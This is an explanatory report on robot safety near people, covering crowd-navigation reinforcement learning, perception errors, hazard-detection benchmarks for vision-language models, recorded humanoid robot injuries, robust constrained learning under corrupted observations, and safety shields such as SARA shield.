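Crowd navigation is among the most studied uses of reinforcement learning for robots near people. In one common design, the policy receives each nearby pedestrian's position, velocity and body radius. The reward typically favours progress towards a destination and penalises collisions.

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) uses CrowdNav, which it describes as one of the most widely adopted simulators for crowd navigation. In the paper's set-up, one robot and 20 people share a 12 m by 12 m square. Each person is a circle with a radius of 30 to 50 cm and a random starting point and destination. A simulator like this has to store every circle's exact position to move it, so researchers often train a policy the easiest way, by copying those positions into its input. The policy then gets no practice with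 uncertain readings, like a robot arm trained on exact joint positions.

Collision rates in simulated crowds vary widely. With the same number of people and the same floor area, *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports collisions in 2.24% of runs for its own method and 2.72% for an earlier one. In *TASC* (2026), a learned policy for service robots that cannot move sideways collided with a pedestrian in 4.5% of runs with five people and 17.4% of runs with ten.

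Many of the collisions in *TASC* had little to do with perception. In tests with ten people, the pedestrian was approaching faster than the robot in 78% of the collisions, and the robot was moving at less than 0.2 m/s in 38%. A rule that stopped the robot whenever a collision was less than two seconds away raised the collision rate to 30.9%, because pedestrians walked into the stopped robot. With the limit at half a second, the rule prevented only 6% to 15% of collisions.

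These simulated people were less attentive than real ones. The robot was in the pedestrian's field of view in 94% of the collisions in simulations with ten people, and most real pedestrians would presumably have walked around it. The result still suggests a risk to people who are looking at a phone or who cannot step aside quickly, such as someone with a walking frame.

#### Tracked positions instead of exact ones

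Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *NavG*, built a reinforcement-learning system for a car-like robot about 80 cm long and tested it in simulation with the output of real detection software. They ran it 50 times in each of eight simulated corridors, lobbies and mazes. The robot located people with a laser-based tracker in half of the runs and a camera-based detector in the other half.

The policy receives the detected people, the raw laser distances, and *guidance points*, which mark the middle of each gap between obstacles. The raw laser data lets the policy correct some of the detector's mistakes. When someone stands so close to a wall that the tracker misses them, the laser still records a rounded shape, and the robot keeps its distance. When the tracker wrongly reports three people beside a narrow gap, the laser shows straight edges, and the robot goes through.

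The team compared NavG with DRL-VO (an earlier reinforcement-learning method), STC-TEB (a planner that calculates its path without learning), and two reduced versions of NavG.

| Method | Success, static scenarios | Success, moving pedestrians | Passed behind the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| NavG | 96% | 96% | 74% |
| NavG without guidance points | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| NavG without guidance points or its way of combining inputs | 84% | 64% | 44% |
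| DRL-VO | 92% | 78% | 42% |
| STC-TEB | 96% | 72% | 56% |

STC-TEB failed in 4% of runs among static obstacles and 28% among moving pedestrians. Tracking errors probably caused part of the increase, but moving people make the task harder even for a robot that has their exact positions. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same policies with exact positions, so their results don't show how much each cause contributed. They also count runs that took too long as failures and don't report how many failures were collisions.

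Guidance points seem to help because they make passing behind a pedestrian an explicit option. A robot that misjudges a pedestrian's speed can correct the mistake by slowing down if it is passing behind them, but if it is passing in front, they may walk into it. Among the three versions of NavG, those that passed behind more often also succeeded more often. This pattern doesn't hold across all the methods, since STC-TEB passed behind pedestrians more often than DRL-VO but also failed more often.

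NavG also had an advantage in the test because its training had included both detection systems used there. A new detector with different blind spots could give a worse result. The team's trials with a physical robot were a handful of successful demonstrations, too few to establish a collision rate. In one, a pedestrian deliberately stopped in a lobby, and the robot, which had planned to pass behind them, stopped and tried to reverse.

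These studies lack a simple experiment that runs one trained policy in identical crowds, first with exact positions and then with tracked ones, and counts the collisions in each case. The difference would show how many collisions perception error adds. Without it, a developer who reads that a policy collides in 2% of simulated runs has no good way to estimate the collision rate in a real corridor.

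### Hazards around the person

A robot can track everyone perfectly and still hurt someone with what it is carrying. The safe way to carry a cup past a seated person depends on whether the cup contains boiling water, which an ordinary camera may be unable to detect.

Developers increasingly give this kind of judgement to *vision-language models*, which answer questions about images in ordinary language. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested such models as home safety inspectors. Each model explored a simulated home, chose where to look, and reported the hazards it found. Across 1,000 tasks covering five categories of common household hazard, the best model scored 34.7% and a human inspector scored 98.0%.

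The score is F1, which combines *precision*, P (the share of reported hazards that are real), and *recall*, R (the share of real hazards that the model reports):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Yao and colleagues found that precision was far higher than recall across the models. Most of the models' errors were therefore missed hazards, which are worse for safety than false alarms. The best model's score of 34.7% means that it found between 21% of the hazards, if all its reports were correct, and 34.7%, if precision and recall were equal. It therefore missed roughly two thirds to four fifths of them. Newer vision-language models have probably improved on this score.

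*TSHA* (2026) tested 22 widely used models on images and videos that contain several hazards at once, including unattended children near dangerous objects and clutter that blocks an escape route. It found substantial weaknesses in the models' ability to recognise indoor hazards.

*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which is separate from Yao and colleagues' similarly named test, examines whether models can detect that a household robot is doing something unsafe. Its developers collected hazards from a language model and from American hospital injury records, then produced videos of them with a physics simulator and video-generating software. They list six areas of the home (bedroom, bathroom, living room, dining room, study and balcony) but omit the kitchen, where a robot would handle most of the knives and boiling water.

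None of these tests involves a policy that acts on the model's answers. A model that identifies a hazard when prompted to look for one may not report it during an ordinary task. Its answer may also come too late. A delay of several seconds can be harmless when the hazard is a loose rug, but not when a child has reached for the kettle.

If constrained reinforcement learning also takes its safety cost from the model's output, missed hazards distort what the robot learns. Suppose a policy may carry objects dangerously in at most 1% of sessions, and the model recognises the danger only 30% of the time. A policy that appears to be exactly at the limit is actually dangerous in about 3.3% of sessions. If the model always misses one kind of hazard, such as hot liquid, the robot can spill tea on people without any cost being recorded, so the safety cost does not train it to carry tea carefully.

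### Recorded injuries

A robot may injure someone because it misperceived the person or because its movements did not depend on information about people. To distinguish the two, an investigator can ask whether the robot would have moved differently if it had received the person's exact position. If so, a perception error contributed to the injury; otherwise, a better camera would not have prevented it. The investigator needs a log of the detector's output, the program that was controlling the motors, and any remote-control commands to answer this. News reports and videos rarely include them.

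The best-known recent cases happened at shows and demonstrations in China and involved humanoids, most of them made by Unitree. Analysts estimate that more than 85% of the roughly 15,000 humanoids installed worldwide in 2025 were in China, according to SOL's *Robô humanoide atinge menina no rosto na China* (2026). The concentration of cases there therefore doesn't mean that Chinese robots are more dangerous than others.

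#### Robots under remote control

The most serious of these injuries happened on 12 November 2025 at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, when a humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed stitches. The details come mainly from Ziniu News (紫牛新闻), in *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). The girl's mother, who had watched the museum's security footage, said the robot approached the children under a staff member's control, took two steps forward and spun round with its leg raised, while her daughter stood still. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made an error operating the robot. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* adds that the operator was using a remote control.

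The museum and the family were disputing compensation but agreed that a person was directing the robot, so this case has the best-supported account of what was controlling the robot. The operator misjudged the distance. It is unknown whether the robot had any person detection that could have overridden his commands. The family asked for the operating log, the operator's training records and an investigation report, but nobody had produced them by late August 2026.

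Incident databases can obscure the cause of an injury. *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior". The entry's text is AI-generated and conflicts with both the museum's and the family's accounts. A count of autonomous robot injuries based on such entries would include this one by mistake.

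The kick in Xinjiang on 1 June 2026 was similar. A humanoid, reportedly a Unitree G1, was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi's botanical garden when it kicked a boy in the stomach. He was not seriously hurt. The kick could have come from a stored routine that doesn't account for bystanders or from a person pressing a button. 林 reports in *新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地*, on the Hong Kong news site HK01, that the boy's parent said the park's manager was controlling the robot.

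Other outlets repeated this, but their reports seem to go back to the same parent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* concludes that the exact cause was not established and lists remote operation among the systems that may have been involved.

Accounts of the video disagree about what the robot did after kicking the boy. Sing Tao Headline (星島頭條), in *机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童* (2026), reports that it immediately stopped performing and backed away. Newsbeast's *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ κλώτσησε παιδί στο στομάχι κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης πολεμικών τεχνών* reports that it staggered, recovered its balance and carried on with the show. If it stopped, an operator may have intervened or the software may have reacted to the contact, but if it carried on, it may have been playing a fixed sequence of movements. Neither account shows whether the robot had detected the boy.

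A humanoid robot frightened a woman in Macau. Its operator worked for a tutoring centre that used the robot for publicity, police told the news agency Lusa, according to SOL.

#### Robots that copy or recover

In another case, a G1 kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements, according to the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). The kick may not have been a malfunction, although the AI-generated entry treats it as one. A robot can copy a kick from the angles of someone's hips and knees without data on where that person is standing. If the person is within reach and facing the robot, a perfect copy of the kick will hit them, even though the robot has read their pose correctly.

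The case most likely to have involved a learned policy dates from early 2026. Futurism describes a video in which a G1 loses its balance in front of a crowd, falls, and thrashes its limbs, hitting a man in the nose and making it bleed. The man, who appeared to be the robot's operator, had tried to catch it.

Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for Booster Robotics, another robot company, blamed reinforcement learning. He wrote that Unitree trains its robot "to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". This is plausible, because a policy for standing up needs the robot's joint angles and body tilt, but if nothing in its input represents a nearby person, it cannot take one into account. If the reward depends only on getting up, it does not penalize wild movements near someone's face. To prevent this, the designers would have to add people to the input and the reward, limit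 the force of the joints, or have the robot go limp after a fall, though going limp has its own risks if the robot is still falling.

But Chen is an outsider who inferred his explanation from a video, and he has a commercial interest in the matter if he works where he says he does. Futurism notes that in other videos, G1 robots often thrash after falling, but not always. That is consistent with a learned recovery policy that is sometimes switched off, a balance controller that keeps running after a fall, or an operator still sending commands. Unitree could settle the question by publishing which program was running.

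#### Cases with no established cause

In February 2026, a humanoid robot about 1.6 m tall was performing in a shopping centre in Chengdu when it left its preset path, moved towards the crowd, and knocked over and bruised an elderly person. China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), reports the case but gives no cause. The preset path suggests that the robot was moving by itself, following a program. It may have lost track of its position, slipped, or received a wrong command. Any of these could have sent it into the crowd if it had no way to detect people.

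Some indirect evidence suggests that safety at robot shows depends on the robots' surroundings rather than their perception. An amusement-park manager told China Newsweek that the usual precautions are to keep the robot on a stage, or to put up a barrier and have someone watch. He said that beginners can very easily learn to operate a robot by remote control, and that the industry has no common standard for how far away the audience should be. The shows in Xiangyang, Urumqi and Chengdu had no barrier.

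Press accounts also tend to blame perception errors without evidence. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* mentions another robot that fell over at a school sports day after "getting confused by the presence of too many people". It cites no source for this, and a robot can trip without having detected anyone. The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) covers a Unitree H1 that lunged at a festival-goer in Tianjin who was holding out a hand. It attributes the incident to "a programming or sensor error", which doesn't establish whether perception failed. A sensor error would mean that the robot misperceived the person, while a programming error might mean that it ignored them.

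Incidents without an audience seldom become public. Futurism also mentions a whistleblower at Figure AI, an American maker of humanoids, who described a robot that malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a deep gash in the steel door. The reports therefore reflect where people were filming more than which robots are most dangerous. Nobody can calculate an injury rate from them without knowing how many hours robots spend near people.

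None of these reports traces an injury to a misread emotion or activity. That is weak evidence that such injuries don't happen, because a reporter watching a video cannot know whether or how the software labeled the victim. The robots at these shows may not have had software for either task. The closest documented case is still the fatal Uber crash of 2018, and investigators could trace the car's failure to predict the woman's path only because its computer kept a log.

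## Can a policy be trained to tolerate perception errors?

Training a policy with perception errors can make it much safer when it meets errors of the same kind, but usually makes it somewhat slower or less useful. The most detailed evidence comes from simulated vehicles with no people around them. The errors in those tests are small shifts in the numbers the policy receives, a much milder problem than a person missing from the data.

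### Acting on a corrupted state

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, describe the problem formally. The world is in a state s. An error turns s into a corrupted state ν(s), and the policy chooses its action from ν(s). The next state, the reward and the cost still depend on the true s. If a worker's hand is 20 cm from a robot arm and the software reports 25 cm, the policy chooses a movement that suits 25 cm and the arm carries it out at 20 cm. (The reward itself contains no error here, unlike the reward of a robot that learns from misread faces.)

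The error has a maximum size ε:

‖ν(s) − s‖ ≤ ε

In the experiments, this means every number in the observation can be wrong by up to ε at the same time. The errors can take any values within that limit, including the most harmful ones at each moment.

This definition suits a wrist position with a known maximum error, but not a missed person or a wrong emotion label. A detector that misses someone removes them from the policy's input, so a policy could be safe against every error up to ε and still hit that person.

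### Why the best policy has no margin

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn the highest reward while keeping its average cost within a limit. Liu and colleagues prove that the best policy's average cost equals the limit whenever exceeding it would earn more reward.

Suppose the limit on average cost is 5. A cautious policy has an average cost of 2 and gets an average reward of 500, while a reckless one has an average cost of 42 and gets 600. A robot could pick the reckless policy at random in 7.5% of its sessions and the cautious one in the rest. Its average cost would be 0.925 × 2 + 0.075 × 42 = 5, which is within the limit, and its average reward would be 507.5, which is more than the cautious policy gets alone. The same kind of mixing improves any policy whose average cost is below the limit, so the best policy has an average cost equal to the limit, and any error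 that adds cost pushes it over.

An error that increases the robot's reward can be just as dangerous. The best policy already earns the most reward possible within the cost limit, so an error that makes it earn more must push it over the limit. In the example of the worker's hand, the false reading of 25 cm makes a shorter path look acceptable. The arm finishes sooner but passes closer to the hand, and a manager who monitors only output sees an improvement. Liu and colleagues note that speed and progress are usually easy to measure, while a safety problem may not show up until a collision.

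A fall in reward is no proof of safety either, since an error can make a robot both slower and more dangerous.

### How much harm can one error do?

Liu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the extra cost from a single corrupted observation in state s:

extra cost ≤ 2Lε(pC + γC/(1 − γ))

- L measures how sharply the policy's choice of action changes with the observation. If two observations are a distance x apart, at most a share Lx of the probability moves from some actions to others.
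- ε is the largest possible error.
- p is the highest probability, over all actions, that the next step from s leads to an unsafe state.
- C is the highest possible cost of one step.
- γ is the discount factor.

With L = 0.5, ε = 0.05, p = 0.1, C = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is

2 × 0.5 × 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9/0.1) = 0.05 × 9.1 = 0.455

If a collision costs 1, a single wrong reading could add almost half a collision to the expected cost.

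The true figure is probably far lower. Of the 9.1 in the bracket, 9 comes from assuming that after one wrong action the robot incurs the maximum cost at every later step. If the worst action led to a future cost of 0.2, the bracket would shrink to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 and the bound to 0.014. The factor of 2 is also unnecessary when costs are never negative, and removing it lowers the original bound to about 0.23. The bound also assumes that the error points in the worst direction, in a state where the policy is as sensitive as L allows.

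A similar bound for errors at every step is almost useless with these numbers. It allows a cost about 8.6 above the policy's limit, when the highest possible cost is 10.

According to the formula, smaller errors and a policy that reacts smoothly to its input both help. A policy that switches abruptly from "continue" to "retreat" when a hand comes within 20 cm has no finite L, so the bound does not apply to it.

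Designers can smooth such a policy by adding random noise to its input. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) analyses policies of this kind. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, an error of 0.05 in one input value shifts at most about 20% of the probability between actions, however abrupt the original policy is. The drawback is that the robot always has to work with less accurate data.

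### The Car-Run experiment

In Car-Run, one of Liu and colleagues' simulated tasks, a car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries. Each of the 200 steps in a run adds a cost of 1 if the car is outside the boundaries and another 1 if it is speeding. The cost limit for a run is 5. The learning algorithm multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward, increasing the weight while the cost is above the limit.

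The team then added errors of up to 0.05 to the car's observations. At each step, a program used learned estimates of future cost to search for the error that would make the policy choose the most costly action. The table compares four ways of training the policy.

| Training | Reward without errors | Cost without errors | Cost with random errors | Cost with worst-case errors | Reward with worst-case errors |
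|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 561 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 184 | 625 |
| Random noise | 557 | 0 | 1.0 | 184 | 584 |
| Penalty for abrupt changes | 534 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 | 567 |
| Worst-case errors | 506 | 0 | 0 | About 0 | 553 |

The policy trained without errors used hardly any of its cost limit, so it was more cautious than the theoretical best. Worst-case errors still raised its cost from 0.16 to about 184 and its reward from 561 to 625. A cost of 184 means the car broke a rule in roughly nine steps out of ten, presumably by speeding, since faster driving earns more. Errors chosen to raise the reward instead of the cost had almost exactly the same effect.

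A more common test would have missed this problem. Researchers often test ordinary reinforcement learning with errors that change the policy's actions as much as possible. In Car-Run, such errors cut the reward to 501 but left the cost at 0.04. A developer who ran only that test would conclude that perception errors make the car slow but safe.

Training on random noise made the car much safer against random noise but did not protect it against worst-case errors. Training on worst-case errors reduced safety violations to about zero, but the car earned 10% less reward when its observations were free of errors. In this method, the program corrupts the policy's observations during training and gradually raises the maximum error, because large errors at the start could stop the policy from exploring.

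The penalty for abrupt changes discourages the policy from choosing very different actions for similar observations. It helped the car a great deal but didn't help a simulated four-legged robot on the same task. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops this approach further, still for errors of at most ε.

Training for robustness reduced reward more in other tasks. When the vehicles had to drive or fly in a circle without leaving a safe region, training on worst-case errors cut the reward earned without perception errors from 447 to 270 for the car and from 707 to 310 for a drone. A safety score alone would not reveal some failures. One drone policy had no safety violations on the straight course because it hardly moved, and it earned a reward of 0.3, compared with 346 for the ordinary policy.

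These results don't transfer directly to robots near people. The car has to respect two fixed lines and a speed limit, whereas a person may step aside or reach for a tool. Real perception errors are also neither random nor worst-case. A loose sleeve can shift a camera's estimate of wrist position the same way all day, and that may happen to be the dangerous way. The worst error in Car-Run may have been just as simple. If the car's speed is part of its observation, a speedometer that always reads slightly low would presumably make it speed. The costs of 16.7 and 184 are best treated as two ends of a range, and the experiment can't show where a real camera would fall between them.

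### Errors that build up over time

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *TCRL* with simulated balls and cars. The ordinary Car-Run policy failed again, with a cost of 282 under worst-case errors. Noise training worked better this time and cut that cost to 59, but the standard deviation was 80, so some runs were probably safe and others very unsafe. In a similar task with a ball, noise training raised the cost from 11 to 141. The 2022 finding that random noise is unreliable protection has therefore held up, although the effect of noise varies more than the first Car-Run result suggested.

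Xu and colleagues also tested *linked* errors, in which each error can differ from the previous one only by a limited amount. This limit grows as the errors get larger, so the estimate can drift further and further from the truth. A tracker that gradually loses a person behaves somewhat like this. The table gives the safety cost for policies trained on Liu and colleagues' worst-case errors and for policies trained with TCRL, a new method designed for linked errors.

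| Task | Worst-case training, separate errors | Worst-case training, linked errors | TCRL, separate errors | TCRL, linked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.6 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 4.6 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Linked errors defeated the older training in both ball tasks, even though they stay within the same ε. Liu and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe under the most dangerous error within ε is safe under all others within it, so the older training can't always have used the most dangerous errors. The program searches for the most dangerous error but doesn't always find it. It picks each error separately, presumably as if no more would follow, so it can miss a sequence that does its damage gradually.

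Liu and colleagues' own results show a similar weakness. A drone trained on cost-raising errors had a cost of 3.0 when tested on the same kind of error, but 13.5, well above the limit of 5, when tested on reward-raising errors.

TCRL takes a different approach and doesn't simulate an attacker. It learns a pessimistic estimate of future cost:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next true state, and the maximum covers every action a′ the policy might choose for some observation within ε of s′. Training then keeps this estimate below the cost limit. When Xu and colleagues removed this part of the method, the cost under linked errors in Ball-Run rose from 1.6 to 27.6. But when errors were separate, TCRL did worse than the older training in all four tasks, so developers still need to know which kind of error their robot will face.

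In 2023, *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* described adversarial training, which includes training on worst-case errors, as "not yet ready for real-world robot learning". The 2026 tests still use simple simulated bodies, without cameras or people, so they give little reason to change that verdict for robots near people.

### Practising with faulty sensors

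A developer can also reproduce the faults of real sensors in the simulator, such as missed images, delays and shifted positions. How long each fault lasts matters as much as its size. If the simulator draws a new error for every image, the policy can learn to rely on averaging across images, but averaging doesn't remove an error that stays the same for the whole session, so the policy then has to learn to keep the robot farther from people.

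Training a policy to tolerate failures to detect people is harder. It can learn to slow down when someone it was tracking disappears, but if a person never appears in its input, the only precaution it can learn is to move slowly wherever people might be.

NavG, a navigation system for a car-like robot, is one of the few trained on the output of real detection software around simulated pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues changed the source of the pedestrian positions after each pass through the eight training scenarios. The four sources were the simulator's exact positions, the same positions with added noise, a laser-based detector and a camera-based detector.

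NavG's reward also encourages the robot to keep a margin. It starts to subtract points when the robot comes within a "safe" distance of an obstacle, well before the "dangerous" distance that carries the full penalty. This discourages passing very close to someone even when the positions are exact.

Zhang and colleagues explain that a robot exploring on its own collides, and is punished, so often that it tends to learn to stand still. They therefore steered the robot by keyboard to provide successful examples, and it learned from these as well as from its own experience.

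NavG had the highest success rate of the methods the team tested in simulation. But the team didn't compare it with a version trained only on exact positions, so it is unknown how much training with realistic detector errors helped. The guidance points and the raw laser data may have helped more.

### Memory and belief

A policy that acts on a single image can't tell an empty room from one where the detector has just missed someone. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) therefore treats crowd navigation as a *partially observable* problem, in which the robot knows its own full state but only part of each pedestrian's.

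In theory, the ideal input for such a problem is a *belief*, which is the probability of each possible true state given everything the robot has observed. Suppose a robot assigns a 95% probability to someone standing beside a table, and its detector then finds nobody there in the next five images. If the detector misses a person in 30% of images at random and correctly reports an empty spot 99% of the time, the probability that someone is there should fall to about 5%.

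Now suppose a trolley has rolled in front of the camera. The images would show nobody whether or not the person was still there, so the belief should stay at 95%. A robot that assumed its misses were random would wrongly become confident that the spot was empty. To keep a correct belief, a robot needs a good model of how its perception fails, including how long the failures last.

Calculating exact beliefs is rarely practical when many people are present, so designers often give the policy some memory and let it learn what to remember. NavG's policy receives the previous and current laser scans, so it can infer how fast something is moving even if the tracker gets the speed wrong. It also receives its last three actions, which reduces swerving from side to side. Two scans can make up for only a brief failure, though, and a person may stay hidden behind a shelf for much longer.

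Another approach is to repair the observation before the policy uses it. Some defences do this with *diffusion models*, neural networks that learn to turn noisy data into realistic data. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the best of these defences can cope with a restricted kind of error even when ε is large. But a realistic observation can still be false. If the camera never recorded a person in a corridor, the image of an empty corridor looks realistic, and the model has no way to recover the person.

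### Giving the policy a confidence score

A policy can adjust its caution to each reading if it also receives the perception module's confidence score. Suppose the estimated position of a hand is within 5 cm of the truth when confidence is high and within 20 cm when it is low. Without the score, a robot arm always has to stay more than 20 cm from the estimated position. With the score, it can work closer when confidence is high and back off when it is low.

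Using the confidence score makes the robot more efficient but also more dependent on that score. If the software reports high confidence in a position that is wrong by 20 cm, the arm that ignores confidence still avoids the hand, while the arm that relies on it may hit the hand. Emotion recognisers with badly calibrated scores for older faces would create the same problem. The policy also has to practise with errors that come with realistic scores, because it won't learn to use confidence in a simulator that supplies exact positions.

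*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* addresses uncertainty for robots in simulated crowds using conformal prediction, a statistical method that draws a region around each prediction, instead of a neural network's own confidence score. The region is reliable only while people behave much as they did in the data used to calculate it.

A robot can also act to keep its perception reliable. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, added a recovery controller to robot arms that had learned by imitation. The controller steers the arm back towards positions where its camera has a clear view of the target and the image resembles those in the demonstrations. In a simulated lifting task with a distracting object of the same shape but a different colour, the controller raised one policy's success rate from 48% to 80%.

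The tests involved objects rather than people, and the method assumes that nothing blocks the view of the target in ways that the demonstrations didn't include. Handovers often break that assumption because the arm and the object hide the person's hand just before contact.

### Penalising the worst sessions

An average can hide rare disasters. Suppose one policy causes an injury with a cost of 100 in one of every hundred sessions and no cost in the rest, while another causes a harmless delay with a cost of 1 in every session. Both average a cost of 1 per session, so ordinary constrained reinforcement learning treats them as equally safe.

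*Risk-averse* training is based on the worst sessions instead. One common measure, conditional value at risk, is the average cost of the worst sessions, where the designer chooses what share of sessions to include. For the worst 5%, it is 20 for the policy that sometimes injures people and 1 for the one that causes delays, so a limit of 2 would rule out the first policy.

*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* combines a risk-sensitive method with conformal prediction, so its overall collision rate alone doesn't measure how much risk aversion contributes.

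Risk-averse training also depends on which failures occur in the simulator. If a detector misses someone in one session out of 10,000, that session has little influence on the average of the worst 5% of sessions. If the simulator always supplies exact positions, even its worst sessions contain no perception errors.

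## Can an independent safety layer stop a policy that has misread a person?

Training can't prepare a policy for every perception error, and it helps least when a detector misses someone altogether. Many designs therefore put a safety shield between the policy and the motors to replace any movement that could hurt someone, regardless of why the policy proposed it. If the policy mistakes a withdrawing hand for an offered one, the shield stops the arm before it reaches the hand, provided the shield has the hand's correct position.

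### How SARA shield checks a movement

SARA shield comes from the Technical University of Munich and has a mathematical safety proof. The name stands for "Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis". Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, introduced the method for robot arms that learn by reinforcement. Their policy chooses a new target for the arm's joints every 200 ms. The shield runs every 4 ms, so it checks the movement towards each target up to 50 times. Each check has four steps:

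1. The shield takes the next 4 ms of the proposed movement and adds a stopping manoeuvre, in which the arm brakes along the same path until it is still.
2. It computes all the space the arm would pass through during this plan.
3. It computes all the space the person could occupy in the same period, given the measured positions of their joints, the largest possible measurement error and a top speed of 2.0 m/s in any direction.
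4. If the two regions do not meet, the arm carries out the next 4 ms of the movement. If they meet, the arm continues with the last plan that passed the check, which means that it brakes.

Suppose an arm is moving towards a hand that the sensors place 60 cm away. The arm needs 0.2 s to stop and travels 10 cm in that time. The hand could move 40 cm in the same 0.2 s, and the measurement could be wrong by 2 cm. These distances add up to 52 cm, which is less than 60 cm, so the arm may continue. If the measured gap were 50 cm, the space the arm needs to stop would overlap the space the hand could occupy by 2 cm, and the arm would brake.

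The safety proof works by induction. The arm starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. It begins to move only if it will still have a verified stopping manoeuvre 4 ms later. At that point, the arm follows a new plan if one passes the check. Otherwise, it uses the manoeuvre it already has, which ends in another standstill. The arm therefore always has a verified way to stop while it is moving. The check allows for every movement by the person up to 2.0 m/s, so an unexpected movement within that limit doesn't invalidate the manoeuvre.

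The proof doesn't rule out all contact, since a person can still walk into an arm that has stopped. It no longer holds if someone moves faster than the assumed limit, or if the measurement error is larger than the shield allows for.

### The 2022 experiments

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with a six-joint arm on a table. The simulated person's movements came from a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to the table and using a wrench. To vary the encounters, the simulator shifted the person's position by up to 20 cm and the start of the recording by up to a second. The policy received the positions of the person's wrists and head relative to the arm's end, along with the arm's own position, speed and target. The policy lost a point for every step until the arm reached the target. Each policy trained for 6,000 episodes, and a collision ended an episode early.

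| Task | Result | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | Episodes in which the moving arm hit the person | About 20% | None |
| Random targets | Targets reached by the end of training | About 65% | About 65% |
| Person blocks the direct path | Episodes in which the moving arm hit the person | Nearly all at first, later about 25% | None |
| Person blocks the direct path | Outcome of learning | Did not learn to reach the target | Learned to go round the person |

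With random targets, the shield prevented dangerous collisions without lowering the success rate, although the unshielded policy learned slightly faster. About 10% of shielded episodes ended when the simulated person walked into the stationary arm. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way to the target.

The shield helped more when the person blocked the direct path. Without the shield, collisions kept ending the episodes before the arm could find another route. Thumm and Althoff also tried more frequent decisions and a large collision penalty, but neither helped the unshielded policy.

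These experiments tested planning more than perception. Thumm and Althoff assume that sensors can measure each human joint within a specified error bound, but they don't give the bound's value. They also treat the state as fully observable and take the person's movements from a recording, so the shield presumably had exact positions. The same shield could do worse in real use if its camera stopped detecting the person.

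The experiments also don't show whether the trained policy would be safe with the shield switched off. A policy trained with a shield never encounters the collisions that the shield prevents, so it may come to depend on the shield to stop it. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023) later built a shield into *Human-Robot Gym*, a set of simulated collaboration tasks, so that researchers could compare learning methods with the shield in place.

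The newest version uses a camera on a real arm and replaces much of the worst-case speed assumption with statistical prediction regions. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* reports that in every test the arm stopped before the operator could reach it, but does not give the number of tests.

### Allowing gentle contact

An arm that must stop before any possible contact spends much of its time waiting when a person works nearby. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* extends SARA shield so that the arm can keep moving if a collision would be gentle enough. When the regions that the arm and the person could occupy overlap, the shield checks whether the arm's kinetic energy is below a limit for the body part that could be hit.

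The limit depends on whether the arm could trap the person, because a hand caught between the arm and a table can't move away on contact as a free hand can. The shield treats a contact as potentially trapping if the person could touch both the arm and a fixed surface, the gap is narrow enough to hold the body part, and some part of the arm could be moving towards the surface. It also checks whether two parts of the arm could close on someone.

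| Body part | Blunt surface | Sharp edge, body part trapped | Sharp edge, body part free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.02 J | 0.2 J |
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.02 J | 0.11 J |

Kinetic energy is ½mv². In one of the framework's tests, the arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kg at the point of contact. With that mass, a blunt arm could touch a hand at 0.48 m/s but a face at only 0.23 m/s. An arm with a sharp edge could touch a free hand at 0.42 m/s and a trapped one at 0.10 m/s.

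To measure how much time the gentler rule saves, the team recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and tightening screws, while the arm stood still. They then simulated the arm moving next to the recorded people. The table shows how far the arm got along its path compared with an arm that had no safety layer.

| Safety method | Share of the path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
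| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop before any possible contact, as in 2022 | 59.2% |
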